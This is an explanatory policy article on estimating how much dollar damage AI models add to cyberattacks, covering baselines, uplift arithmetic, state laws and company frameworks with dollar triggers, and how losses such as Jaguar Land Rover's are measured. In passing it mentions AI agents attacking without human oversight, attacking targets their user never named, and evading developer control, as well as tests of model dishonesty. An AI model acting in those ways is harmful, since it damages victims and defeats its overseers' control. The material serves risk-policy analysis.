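# Estimating the dollar damage an AI model adds to cyberattacks

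## What does it mean for an AI model to add dollar damage to a cyberattack?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems without permission. Criminals and some governments carry out very large numbers of them every year, and did so long before AI models could help. The damage a model adds is therefore the loss with the model available minus the loss that would have occurred without it. If an attacker uses a model and causes a $5 million loss, but would have caused the same loss without it, the model added no damage. Some laws and company safety policies now attach duties to dollar amounts of damage, so how one calculates added damage can affect whether those duties apply.

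### How attacks work and where AI comes in

Most serious attacks happen in stages. The attacker chooses a target and studies it, then gets into its network, perhaps by tricking an employee with an email or by exploiting a vulnerability (a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner never intended). They then spread through the network, and take the step that makes them money only at the end. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behavior, lists 14 kinds of step, from reconnaissance to "impact".

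In a ransomware attack, the intruder scrambles the victim's files and demands money to restore them. In data theft, the intruder copies records to sell them or threaten to publish them. Many ransomware gangs also steal data. Fraud means deceiving someone into handing over money, and it may not involve a break-in. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts fraud together with hacking, partly because a lot of fraud uses data that hackers stole earlier. The study also points out that a victim's loss is often larger than the criminal's gain, since a company that pays a ransom may also lose weeks of production.

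AI can help at several of these stages. According to TechInformed's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 listed finding targets and vulnerabilities and writing malicious code, but said AI systems could not reliably carry out a long attack without a human. That last claim was soon outdated. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, completed a 32-step simulated intrusion into a corporate network in 6 of 10 trials, according to figures collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

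Uplift is the usual word for the improvement in an attacker's success, speed, number of attacks or choice of targets that comes from using AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides it into efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack works), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (reaching richer or better-defended victims). Uplift doesn't always increase damage. For example, a tool that lets a criminal write a deceptive email in one minute instead of ten provides uplift, but total losses may stay the same.

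### Two worlds, one of them invisible

Added damage compares two worlds. Write L₁ for the losses in a world where the model is available, and L₀ for the losses in the same period if it were not. Then

added damage = L₁ − L₀

Statisticians call L₁ and L₀ potential outcomes, and only one of them ever happens. Before a company releases a model, both numbers are forecasts. After the release, nobody can observe what would have happened that year without it.

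Consider again the attacker who used a model and cost the victim $5 million. If the attacker would have got in without the model and done the same harm, the model added nothing. If the attacker would have got in but managed only $3 million of harm, it added $2 million. If the attack would never have taken place, it added the full $5 million. And if the attacker would have spent that month robbing a different company of $4 million, it added $1 million to the world's losses, however little comfort that is to the victim. The traces on the victim's computers could look the same in all four cases. Investigators can sometimes establish that an attacker used AI, which settles L₁ for that attack and leaves L₀ open. (Courts have their own tests of causation for situations like this, and those tests need not agree with the subtraction.)

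### The formula, with invented numbers

Nobody can rerun a year, so people who estimate added damage build a small model of each world and subtract one result from the other. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a form that is standard in risk analysis: how often something starts, times the chance that it runs to completion, times the harm if it does. For cyberattacks they split "how often" in two, which gives four factors:

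expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × loss per success

Expected yearly loss is the average loss per year over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The actual loss in a given year will be above or below this average.

Suppose 100 ransomware gangs attack mid-sized companies. Without AI, each gang makes 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $200 million in damage a year. Now suppose a new AI model comes out when some older ones are already available.

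| World | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Probability of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 20 | 5% | $2 million | $200 million |
| Older models only | 115 | 24 | 5.8% | $2.1 million | about $336 million |
| Older models and the new one | 120 | 25 | 6% | $2.1 million | $378 million |

AI as a whole adds $178 million a year here. The new model adds about $42 million.

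From the top row to the bottom row, the number of gangs rises by a fifth, attempts per gang by a quarter, the success rate by one percentage point and the loss per success by 5%. These changes are small, but they multiply, and together they nearly double the total. Because they multiply, there is no single right way to divide the $178 million increase among the four factors. Changing only the number of gangs would add $40 million, only the attempts $50 million, only the success rate $40 million and only the loss per success $10 million, which sum to $140 million. The other $38 million comes from the factors rising together, so it can't be assigned to any one of them.

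Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are uncorrelated across attackers. If the gangs that make the most attempts are also the most skilled, the product is too low. If AI draws in unskilled newcomers, the overall success rate may fall while total losses rise. The published risk models therefore calculate the product separately for each type of attacker and attack, then add the results.

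### Without what?

The example's two answers, $178 million and $42 million, are both correct. They differ because each is measured against a different baseline, the world used for comparison. There are three baselines to distinguish.

If the baseline is a world with no AI at all, added damage measures the effect of AI as a technology on cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues use this baseline for their cyber estimates. They based it on statistics from roughly the previous two or three years, reasoning that criminals were not yet getting much out of AI then. The baseline gets harder to use every year, because a world without AI can no longer be observed and must increasingly be reconstructed from aging figures.

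If the baseline includes all existing AI except the model in question, added damage measures what releasing that model changes. This measure suits a company deciding whether to release a model, since the company can't withdraw everyone else's. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download and run, takes this approach, arguing that a model adds very little risk if it only offers what is already cheap and available elsewhere. It also acknowledges that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically.

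The objection to this second baseline is that it shifts with each new model. Suppose a company would hold back any model that added more than $100 million a year in damage. The new model in the example adds $42 million, so it passes. If each of the next nine models added another $42 million, they would pass too, and the ten together would add $420 million a year. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the general pattern, in which each model looks safe while the total becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the total could grow exponentially, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that people would gradually come to see the growing harm as normal. This is a good argument against relying on the second baseline alone, though it doesn't make the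 $42 million figure wrong.

Measured this way, the contributions of single models also need not sum to the contribution of AI. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and criminals would be just as happy with either. Removing only one model would prevent no losses, so each model adds zero, yet removing both would prevent $42 million of losses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises a related worry about counting the models that competitors are expected to release: each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

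The third baseline is the same model with its safeguards working, where safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access. Comparing against it shows how much damage is added if those measures fail or the company drops them. If the $42 million describes the new model with no safeguards, and good safeguards would prevent half of it, losses with the safeguarded model would be about $357 million, and removing the safeguards would add $21 million. To account for safeguards, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access and possibly above 1 for a downloadable model, because users can strip its protections. Murray, Quarks and colleagues leave safeguards out and assume that attackers have full use of the model, on the grounds that determined attackers could get around the protections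 of the time. Both choices are defensible, but an estimate for a model without safeguards measures something different from an estimate for the product a company actually sells.

People often don't state the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have no shared baseline. When Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of the three leading American developers, only Google DeepMind's specified one ("without generative AI"). In the invented example, omitting the baseline makes the answer uncertain by a factor of four.

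Giving the answer in dollars rather than as a percentage also matters, because the same percentage increase does more harm when the starting total is larger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The new model in the example raises losses by about 12% over the older models. A 12% increase in losses from all cybercrime, which Lukosiute and colleagues put at very roughly $500 billion a year, would be about $60 billion a year.

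### How a model can be used and add nothing

The simplest way a model can be used in an attack without adding damage is substitution, where another model or an ordinary hacking tool would have worked as well. People tend to assume this too readily. Some companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue that this would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged only if bad actors knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing extra from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more harmful in combination.

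A model can also help with a step that was never the obstacle. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage succeeds, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the 5% in the example comes from four stages with chances of 100%, 50%, 20% and 50%. A model that does the first stage beautifully leaves the product at 5%. A model that lifts the third stage from 20% to 24% brings it to 6%, which is the whole improvement in the table. An investigator might find the first model's work all over the attack and hardly notice the second's. (Help with an easy stage can still matter if it saves time, but then it shows up as more attempts.)

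The estimated damage that an AI model adds can also be negative. In two of the nine scenarios that Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies, expected losses were lower with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. The reasons given were that the tools would slow skilled attackers down and sometimes mislead them. This is weak evidence that AI reduces losses, because the estimates came from language models playing the part of human experts, and Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the drop is an artifact of how the simulated experts set their uncertainty ranges.

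### Attacks that would not have happened

AI can also add damage by letting attackers reach more targets, which inspecting attacks one by one tends to miss. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, says most corporate defenses assume that skilled attacks take rare expertise and a lot of time, so attackers can only reach a limited number of targets. Many companies have been safe mainly because no skilled attacker had time to target them. If AI makes that expertise easier to get, this protection weakens even though no individual attack becomes more sophisticated.

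In the example, all of the new model's added damage comes from an increase in successful attacks, from about 160 to 180. The loss per success is $2.1 million with or without the model, so the 20 extra victims account for $42 million. There is no way to tell which 20 of the 180 are the extra ones. Suppose the attackers used the new model in all 180 cases. Adding up "losses from attacks involving the model" would then give $378 million, nine times the added damage.

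### One attack or a whole year

Every figure in the table is a yearly total. Several laws instead use the single-incident loss, the total from one attack or one connected event, which cannot be worked out from a yearly total. The gangs in the example cause $378 million of losses a year without any victim losing more than a few million. Ten times as many gangs would cause more than $3 billion a year, still without a large incident. By contrast, a 1% yearly chance of a single $10 billion attack adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss, although no such attack would happen in 99 years out of 100.

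Lukosiute and colleagues describe cybercrime as many small, common events. They compare yearly losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars with a high-end estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that spread around the world in 2017. A model could therefore add a great deal of damage per year while hardly changing the chance of a catastrophe. It could also do the reverse, by helping a few very capable attackers do something they could not do before. The added damage would then be in the tail of the distribution, the rare, very large losses, where an average is least informative.

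### Gross and net damage

So far in the example, only attackers have had the model, but defenders can also use it to find vulnerabilities before criminals do, fix them faster and notice intrusions sooner. Gross added damage counts what the model does for attackers. Net added damage subtracts what it does for defenders. Suppose companies in the example use the new model to patch their systems, which lowers the attackers' success rate from 6% to 5.5%. The yearly loss is then about $347 million, and the net addition over the older models is about $10 million, compared with $42 million gross. At a success rate of 5.3%, the net figure is negative, meaning the release has slightly reduced losses.

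Most published estimates are gross, meaning that they don't subtract the harm AI prevents by helping defenders. Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI gives defenders no help, then tested how much that assumption mattered. Their illustrative total for a very capable model with public access was $67.9 billion of added harm a year, most of it from mass-market crime such as phishing. The total fell to $30.7 billion when they assumed that defensive AI cancels 75% of the mass-market harm. Both totals rest on the team's own guesses about the inputs, but they suggest that the choice between gross and net can change an estimate by a factor of two or more. Murray, Quarks and colleagues also leave defenders out, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect could be beneficial and say that the data needed to tell don't exist yet.

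The net figure is the right one for judging whether the world is better off with a model. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, tells firms to weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the risks. But a net figure combines the gains and losses of people in different positions. A bank with a large security team may gain more from the model than it loses, while a small hospital that patches its computers twice a year gets the extra attacks and little of the protection. If companies have to spend more on security because attackers have AI, that spending is also part of the difference between the worlds with and without the model, at least for anyone who counts it as a loss from cybercrime, as Lukosiute and colleagues do.

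## Which laws and company policies set a dollar trigger?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most powerful AI models, and all three use a figure of more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. OpenAI uses the same figure in one policy and a far larger one in another. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had a dollar figure in its policy until 2026. These are dollar triggers, which are rules that impose duties or restrictions when a stated amount of damage occurs or is at risk of occurring. In practice, the amounts mostly determine which risks a company has to plan for and write about. None of these rules sets a limit on the damage an AI model adds.

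### The California definition

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to companies that train such models and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

California's SB 53 includes a $1 billion threshold in its definition of "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, defines the term as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does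 one of three things listed in the law.

A risk threshold normally limits both the size of a harm and its probability, but SB 53's definition sets only the size. Developers have to judge for themselves whether a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 billion attack is "material".

The law doesn't define "materially contribute" either. On an ordinary reading, the phrase doesn't require a comparison with what would have happened without the model, since something can contribute to a loss that would have happened anyway. The threshold also applies to the whole loss, not just the part the model added. Suppose a model acting alone carries out an attack that costs $1.2 billion, and the attackers would have done $800 million of damage without it. The added damage is $400 million, but the loss that counts is $1.2 billion. If a model acting alone instead causes a $900 million loss that nobody could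 have caused otherwise, all of it is added damage, but the attack falls short of the threshold.

### Attacks that a person directs

For cyberattacks, the list of conduct probably matters more than the amount. It covers:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
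- evading the control of the developer or user.

The definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts more or less on its own, whereas for weapons it is enough that the model helps somebody. A criminal who picks a target, gets working attack code from a model and then runs it is supervising the model in a fairly ordinary sense. That attack may fall outside the definition even if it causes $3 billion in damage and the criminal could never have managed it without the model. The ransomware gangs in the earlier example would also fall outside it, however much they stole. Classifying ransomware as extortion rather than a cyberattack doesn't change this, because the same condition applies to both.

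It is unclear how much supervision counts as "meaningful". Suppose a user gives an AI agent a list of 200 companies to attack and doesn't check on it all weekend. A court could decide that the user supervised the attacks by choosing the victims, or that nobody did because nobody monitored the agent. Under the second reading, the law would cover more attacks as agents work alone for longer. If an agent attacks a company that its user never mentioned, the clause on evading control might apply instead.

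The term "single incident" has the same problem. A self-spreading program that hits 10,000 companies in a day looks like one incident. But suppose an unsupervised model breaks into 300 companies over four months through the same software flaw, costing each of them $4 million. The combined loss of $1.2 billion passes the threshold, but if each break-in counts as a separate incident, none comes close.

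### Does lost income count?

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", and a separate clause excludes a loss in the value of equity, such as a fall in the victim's share price. Neither clause mentions lost business income, and counting it can push an attack's damage past $1 billion. Suppose a manufacturer pays a $40 million ransom, spends $110 million restoring its systems and loses $900 million of income while its factories stand idle. The loss is $1.05 billion if the lost income counts and $150 million if it doesn't.

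There is a reasonable case for counting it, because "intangible property" is a broad term and SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally. The exclusion for equity also suggests that lawmakers expected people to read "property" broadly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing, lists that exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Opponents would have had little reason to ask for it if the definition already clearly excluded falling share prices.

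The argument against counting lost income is that income a company never received was not yet its property, and that the legislature could have written "economic loss" but didn't. This narrower reading seems somewhat closer to the law's wording, but the wording doesn't settle the question. Stolen data raises a related problem. After a thief copies a customer database, the owner still has it, so it isn't obvious what the owner has lost in the legal sense.

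### What the law leaves out

SB 53 excludes some risks regardless of the dollar amount. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes risks from information the model outputs if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of any size).

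This last exclusion is the nearest thing in SB 53 to a baseline. It compares the model with a world that has no general-purpose AI, so a developer can't excuse its model because a rival's would give the same answer. But the exclusion covers only information, and an agent that breaks into a network does more than provide information. SB 53 has no matching exclusion for attacks that ordinary hacking software could have carried out just as well.

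### What follows from the $1 billion

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model might reach one. This requirement applies because of their revenue and computing power, before anyone has estimated any damage. The $1 billion figure only determines which risks the framework has to cover, and developers choose the capability thresholds themselves. Passing $1 billion does not block a model's release, and SB 53 does not make the developer pay for the damage. When developers release a new model, they also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. For risks from models used inside the company, they send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

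Actual losses matter for incident reports. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) also counts, but only if it leads to death or bodily injury. So if thieves copied a model and used it to do $500 million of purely financial damage, the developer would apparently not have to report it under either heading. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a separate list of incidents, which includes any property damage from stolen weights.

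A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what it should, makes a false or misleading statement about the risks, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly committee.

### New York and Illinois

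New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. The act closely tracks the California law, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, the third state law of its kind according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*.

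All three laws define catastrophic risk the same way, including the $1 billion threshold and the wording on a single incident and a lack of human oversight. They also all exclude equity losses. The doubts about lost income and supervision therefore apply to all three, and courts in the three states could resolve them differently.

The deadlines and penalties do differ. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original act allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York also added a clause that preserves a large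 developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. This bears directly on causal attribution, or how much of a loss an AI model caused.

Illinois has the same penalties and a 72-hour deadline. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual independent audit from 2028, when its framework duty also begins. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and risk reports. The audit need not include a new estimate of how much damage a model could do.

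### The stricter bill that California's governor vetoed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt, in 2024. It set a lower amount, at least $500 million, and used quite different wording. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", including damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. The model could carry out the attack itself or give somebody "precise instructions" for it, so the damage would count even if a person directed the whole attack. That clause would not have covered an attack that a person directed against a chain of clothes shops, whatever it cost. A separate clause, with the same amount, covered criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human oversight.

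SB 1047 also dealt with some problems that SB 53 leaves open. It referred to a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", which makes it easier to add up the losses from a campaign. It adjusted its $500 million threshold each year for inflation, while the $1 billion in SB 53 is fixed. California's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, but not the one containing the dollar amount. SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

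The consequences were also much heavier. A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A violation that led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for each later one.

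An early draft of the bill came closer to a test of added damage than any of the enacted laws. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the draft counted a capability as hazardous only if the harms it covered would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, meaning one large enough for the bill to apply. The baseline therefore included smaller AI models as well as ordinary hacking tools. The later text kept little of this comparison, but it did exclude harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

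### OpenAI's two amounts

OpenAI uses two dollar thresholds for the worst harms, and one is at least 200 times the other. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage", which OpenAI calls a deliberately high bar. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with the new laws, uses California's figure of $1 billion from a single incident. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the older one is part of the company's own approach to the most serious risks, which goes beyond what the law requires.

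"Economic damage" is broader than damage to property and would ordinarily include lost income. The *Preparedness Framework* does not specify whether the hundreds of billions of dollars must come from one event or can add up over many attacks. A single attack on that scale would cause losses comparable to a year of all cybercrime, far more than any criminal attack has caused. But a moderate increase in ordinary fraud and ransomware could cause the same total over several years.

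OpenAI decides whether it can release a model using capability thresholds, which depend on what the model can do, regardless of the harm that follows. A model reaches the "High" cyber threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three cyber tiers, and the upper two closely resemble High and Critical. OpenAI describes the tiers as incorporating risk estimates, but they contain no dollar amounts.

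OpenAI uses the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars earlier, when it chooses which kinds of capability to track. A capability must offer a plausible route to severe harm, and the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example. This baseline doesn't shift with each new model, but it applies to the choice of categories. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons repeats the comparison with 2021, while the one for cyberattacks mentions only "existing bottlenecks" and gives no date.

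These definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its Astra model might be at the Critical cyber threshold.

### How xAI dropped its figure

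Under xAI's August 2025 policy, the company's models were to apply heightened safeguards to individual user requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of a disaster involving weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure (xAI, 2025). The disaster had to kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. By the end of December, xAI's revised framework had replaced this wording with California's definition of catastrophic risk. The June 30, 2026 version has no dollar amount. In it, xAI undertakes to estimate the probability and severity of harm and to go ahead only if the risk is "acceptable", but gives no number for what is acceptable (xAI, 2026).

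Over the same six months, xAI's assessment of the danger rose. In December it reported that its models were still below a human professional at offensive hacking, and it relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. In June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in several stages of an attack. Removing the $1 billion figure may have mattered little, because the December framework had no numerical test for cyberattacks to go with it. The framework did set numerical limits for other risks: xAI's models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

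### Rules without an amount

Most company policies base their triggers on a model's capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI-testing research group METR, lists capability thresholds first among the elements the policies share.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale" but does not define "severe" with a number. The threshold is otherwise close to a measure of added damage, because it concerns an increase, weighs harm by its probability and, as Anterola and colleagues noted, specifies a baseline without generative AI. Meta's 2025 framework started from outcomes, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, but also gave no dollar amount. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as something to investigate and set no formal threshold for them.

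The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act, has no dollar or euro figure for cyberattacks either. It describes the risk of "cyber offence" as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making it much easier to become an attacker or greatly increasing the harm attackers can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same description. The EU wording covers help to human attackers, so it would easily include the criminal's $3 billion attack, which may fall outside California's definition.

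A company can test a model against a capability threshold before anyone has lost any money, but only if the threshold is worded clearly enough. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 review by Berkeley researchers, criticizes the companies' cyber thresholds for vague terms and unclear baselines. Under OpenAI's wording, for example, two evaluators could watch the same model break into the same test network and disagree about whether the network was "reasonably hardened" or the flaws "operationally relevant". The state laws set a dollar amount, but they also use vague terms, such as "material" and "meaningful", and they give no date or set of tools to compare a model with.

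The table compares the rules that have, or had, an amount.

| Rule | Amount | What counts toward it | Causal wording | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than $1 billion | Property damage or loss in a single incident | "Materially contribute" | None in general; information available from non-AI sources is excluded | Published framework; incident report within 15 days; up to $1 million per violation |
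| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | Same | Published framework; report within 72 hours; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | Same | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least $500 million | Damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes by a model with limited oversight | "Caused or materially enabled" | None in general; information available without a covered model is excluded | No release if the risk is unreasonable; up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
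| OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Economic damage, over no stated period | Harm must be "net new" | Existing tools, for example those of 2021, without frontier AI | OpenAI tracks the capability and sets thresholds for it |
| OpenAI *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | $1 billion | Property damage or losses in a single incident | "Materially contribute" | None stated for the $1 billion | Sets which risks OpenAI assesses; capability tiers guide release |
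| xAI policy of August 2025 (replaced) | Over $1 billion | Damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | "Foreseeable and non-trivial risk" | None stated for the $1 billion | Heightened safeguards on the request |

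## How are the losses from cyberattacks measured?

In late August 2025, hackers broke into the network of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). JLR shut down its systems worldwide and built no cars for about five weeks. Published figures for the cost range from under £200 million to £1.9 billion, mainly because they cover different victims and different kinds of cost. The choice of figure can determine whether an attack passes a $1 billion threshold.

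### The cost items

The costs of a large attack can include:

- money that the attackers take through theft, fraud or a ransom;
- the response, such as hiring investigators, replacing equipment and rebuilding systems;
- interrupted business, meaning the profit a company loses while it can't operate and the wages and rent it still has to pay;
- losses at suppliers and customers;
- legal costs, including fines, settlements and lawyers' fees;
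- extra spending on security afterwards;
- stolen designs, a damaged reputation and other harms that come without an invoice.

Any of these losses can be the largest. *Who Pays?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, and the stolen money was most of the loss. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid a ransom of only $4.4 million in 2021, but ransomware victims usually face larger costs from disruption and recovery. A data breach cost the credit firm Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, $575–700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The breach therefore cost about $220 million or about $1.9 billion, depending on what one includes. One could leave out the $1 billion because Equifax got better security for it,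 and arguably should have had that security already.

These items are easy to add up wrongly. Suppose a factory sells £100 million of cars a week and spends £60 million a week on parts. If an attack closes it for a week, it loses the sales but saves the money for parts, so it is £40 million worse off, or less if it catches up later. Its suppliers lose £60 million of sales but save some costs of their own. Adding the two sales figures gives £160 million, which is far too high because the price of each car includes the price of its parts.

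Some of a victim's costs are gains for someone else, such as fines paid to the government and settlements paid to customers. IT Brew (2025) reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that estimates the cost of major incidents, counts extortion payments but leaves out fines and "apology payments". Assured (2025) quotes the CMC's reasoning that such costs are often "a transfer of costs, rather than the true financial cost". A ransom is also a transfer, but few people would subtract the criminals' gain from the damage.

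The loss from stolen designs is the hardest to estimate because it depends on whether a competitor uses them, perhaps years later. Researchers have tried to infer it from falls in share prices and from court cases, but Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the effect of one theft is statistically difficult to separate from everything else that affects a company.

### Jaguar Land Rover

The lowest figures come from JLR's accounts. JLR (2025) reported £196 million in costs related to the attack for July to September, and JLR (2026) reported another £64 million for the next three months, for a total of £260 million. According to DIGIT, the £196 million didn't include lost sales or extra engineering costs.

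Outside analysts estimated that JLR lost around £50 million a week during the shutdown, as Pearson (2025) reported for Reuters. The CMC estimated £108 million a week, according to BusinessCloud. Over five weeks, these estimates come to about £250 million and £540 million.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC, 2025) used a model to estimate the loss from the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). Its central estimate, published in October 2025, is £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. This covers JLR and more than 5,000 other British organizations, including suppliers and dealers. JLR bears more than half of the loss, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. The CMC said that disruption to operations "generated virtually all of the financial loss" (quoted in Wells, 2025, *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging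 cyber event to hit UK*).

| Figure | Whose loss | What it includes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| £260 million | JLR | Costs JLR booked as cyber-related, July to December 2025 | Company accounts |
| About £250 million | JLR | Five weeks of shutdown at £50 million a week | Outside analysts |
| About £540 million | JLR | Five weeks of shutdown at £108 million a week | CMC model |
| More than £950 million | JLR | Lost earnings and recovery costs | CMC model |
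| £1.9 billion | JLR and over 5,000 other UK organizations | The same, plus losses at suppliers, dealers and local businesses | CMC model |
| About £2.5 billion | JLR | Fall in yearly profit before tax and exceptional items, from all causes | Company accounts |

The drop in profit in the last row is easy to mistake for the loss from the attack. JLR (2026) reported a profit of £14 million for the year to March 2026, down from £2.5 billion the year before. But JLR also faced American tariffs and a weak Chinese market, and it was winding down its old Jaguar models. To measure the loss from the attack, we would have to compare the year's profit with what it would have been without the attack, rather than with the previous year's profit. JLR doesn't say how much each cause contributed to the drop.

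The CMC made its estimate before the recovery was over. It expected full production to return only in January 2026, based on how long JLR took to restart after the first Covid lockdown, as Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports. That proved too pessimistic, because production was back to normal by mid-November, though JLR then needed more time to ship cars around the world. The figure is too low as a measure of the total damage because it leaves out any ransom and all losses outside Britain, although the attack also stopped JLR's factories abroad. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security firm ImmuniWeb, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* that stolen trade secrets could eventually cost JLR much more.

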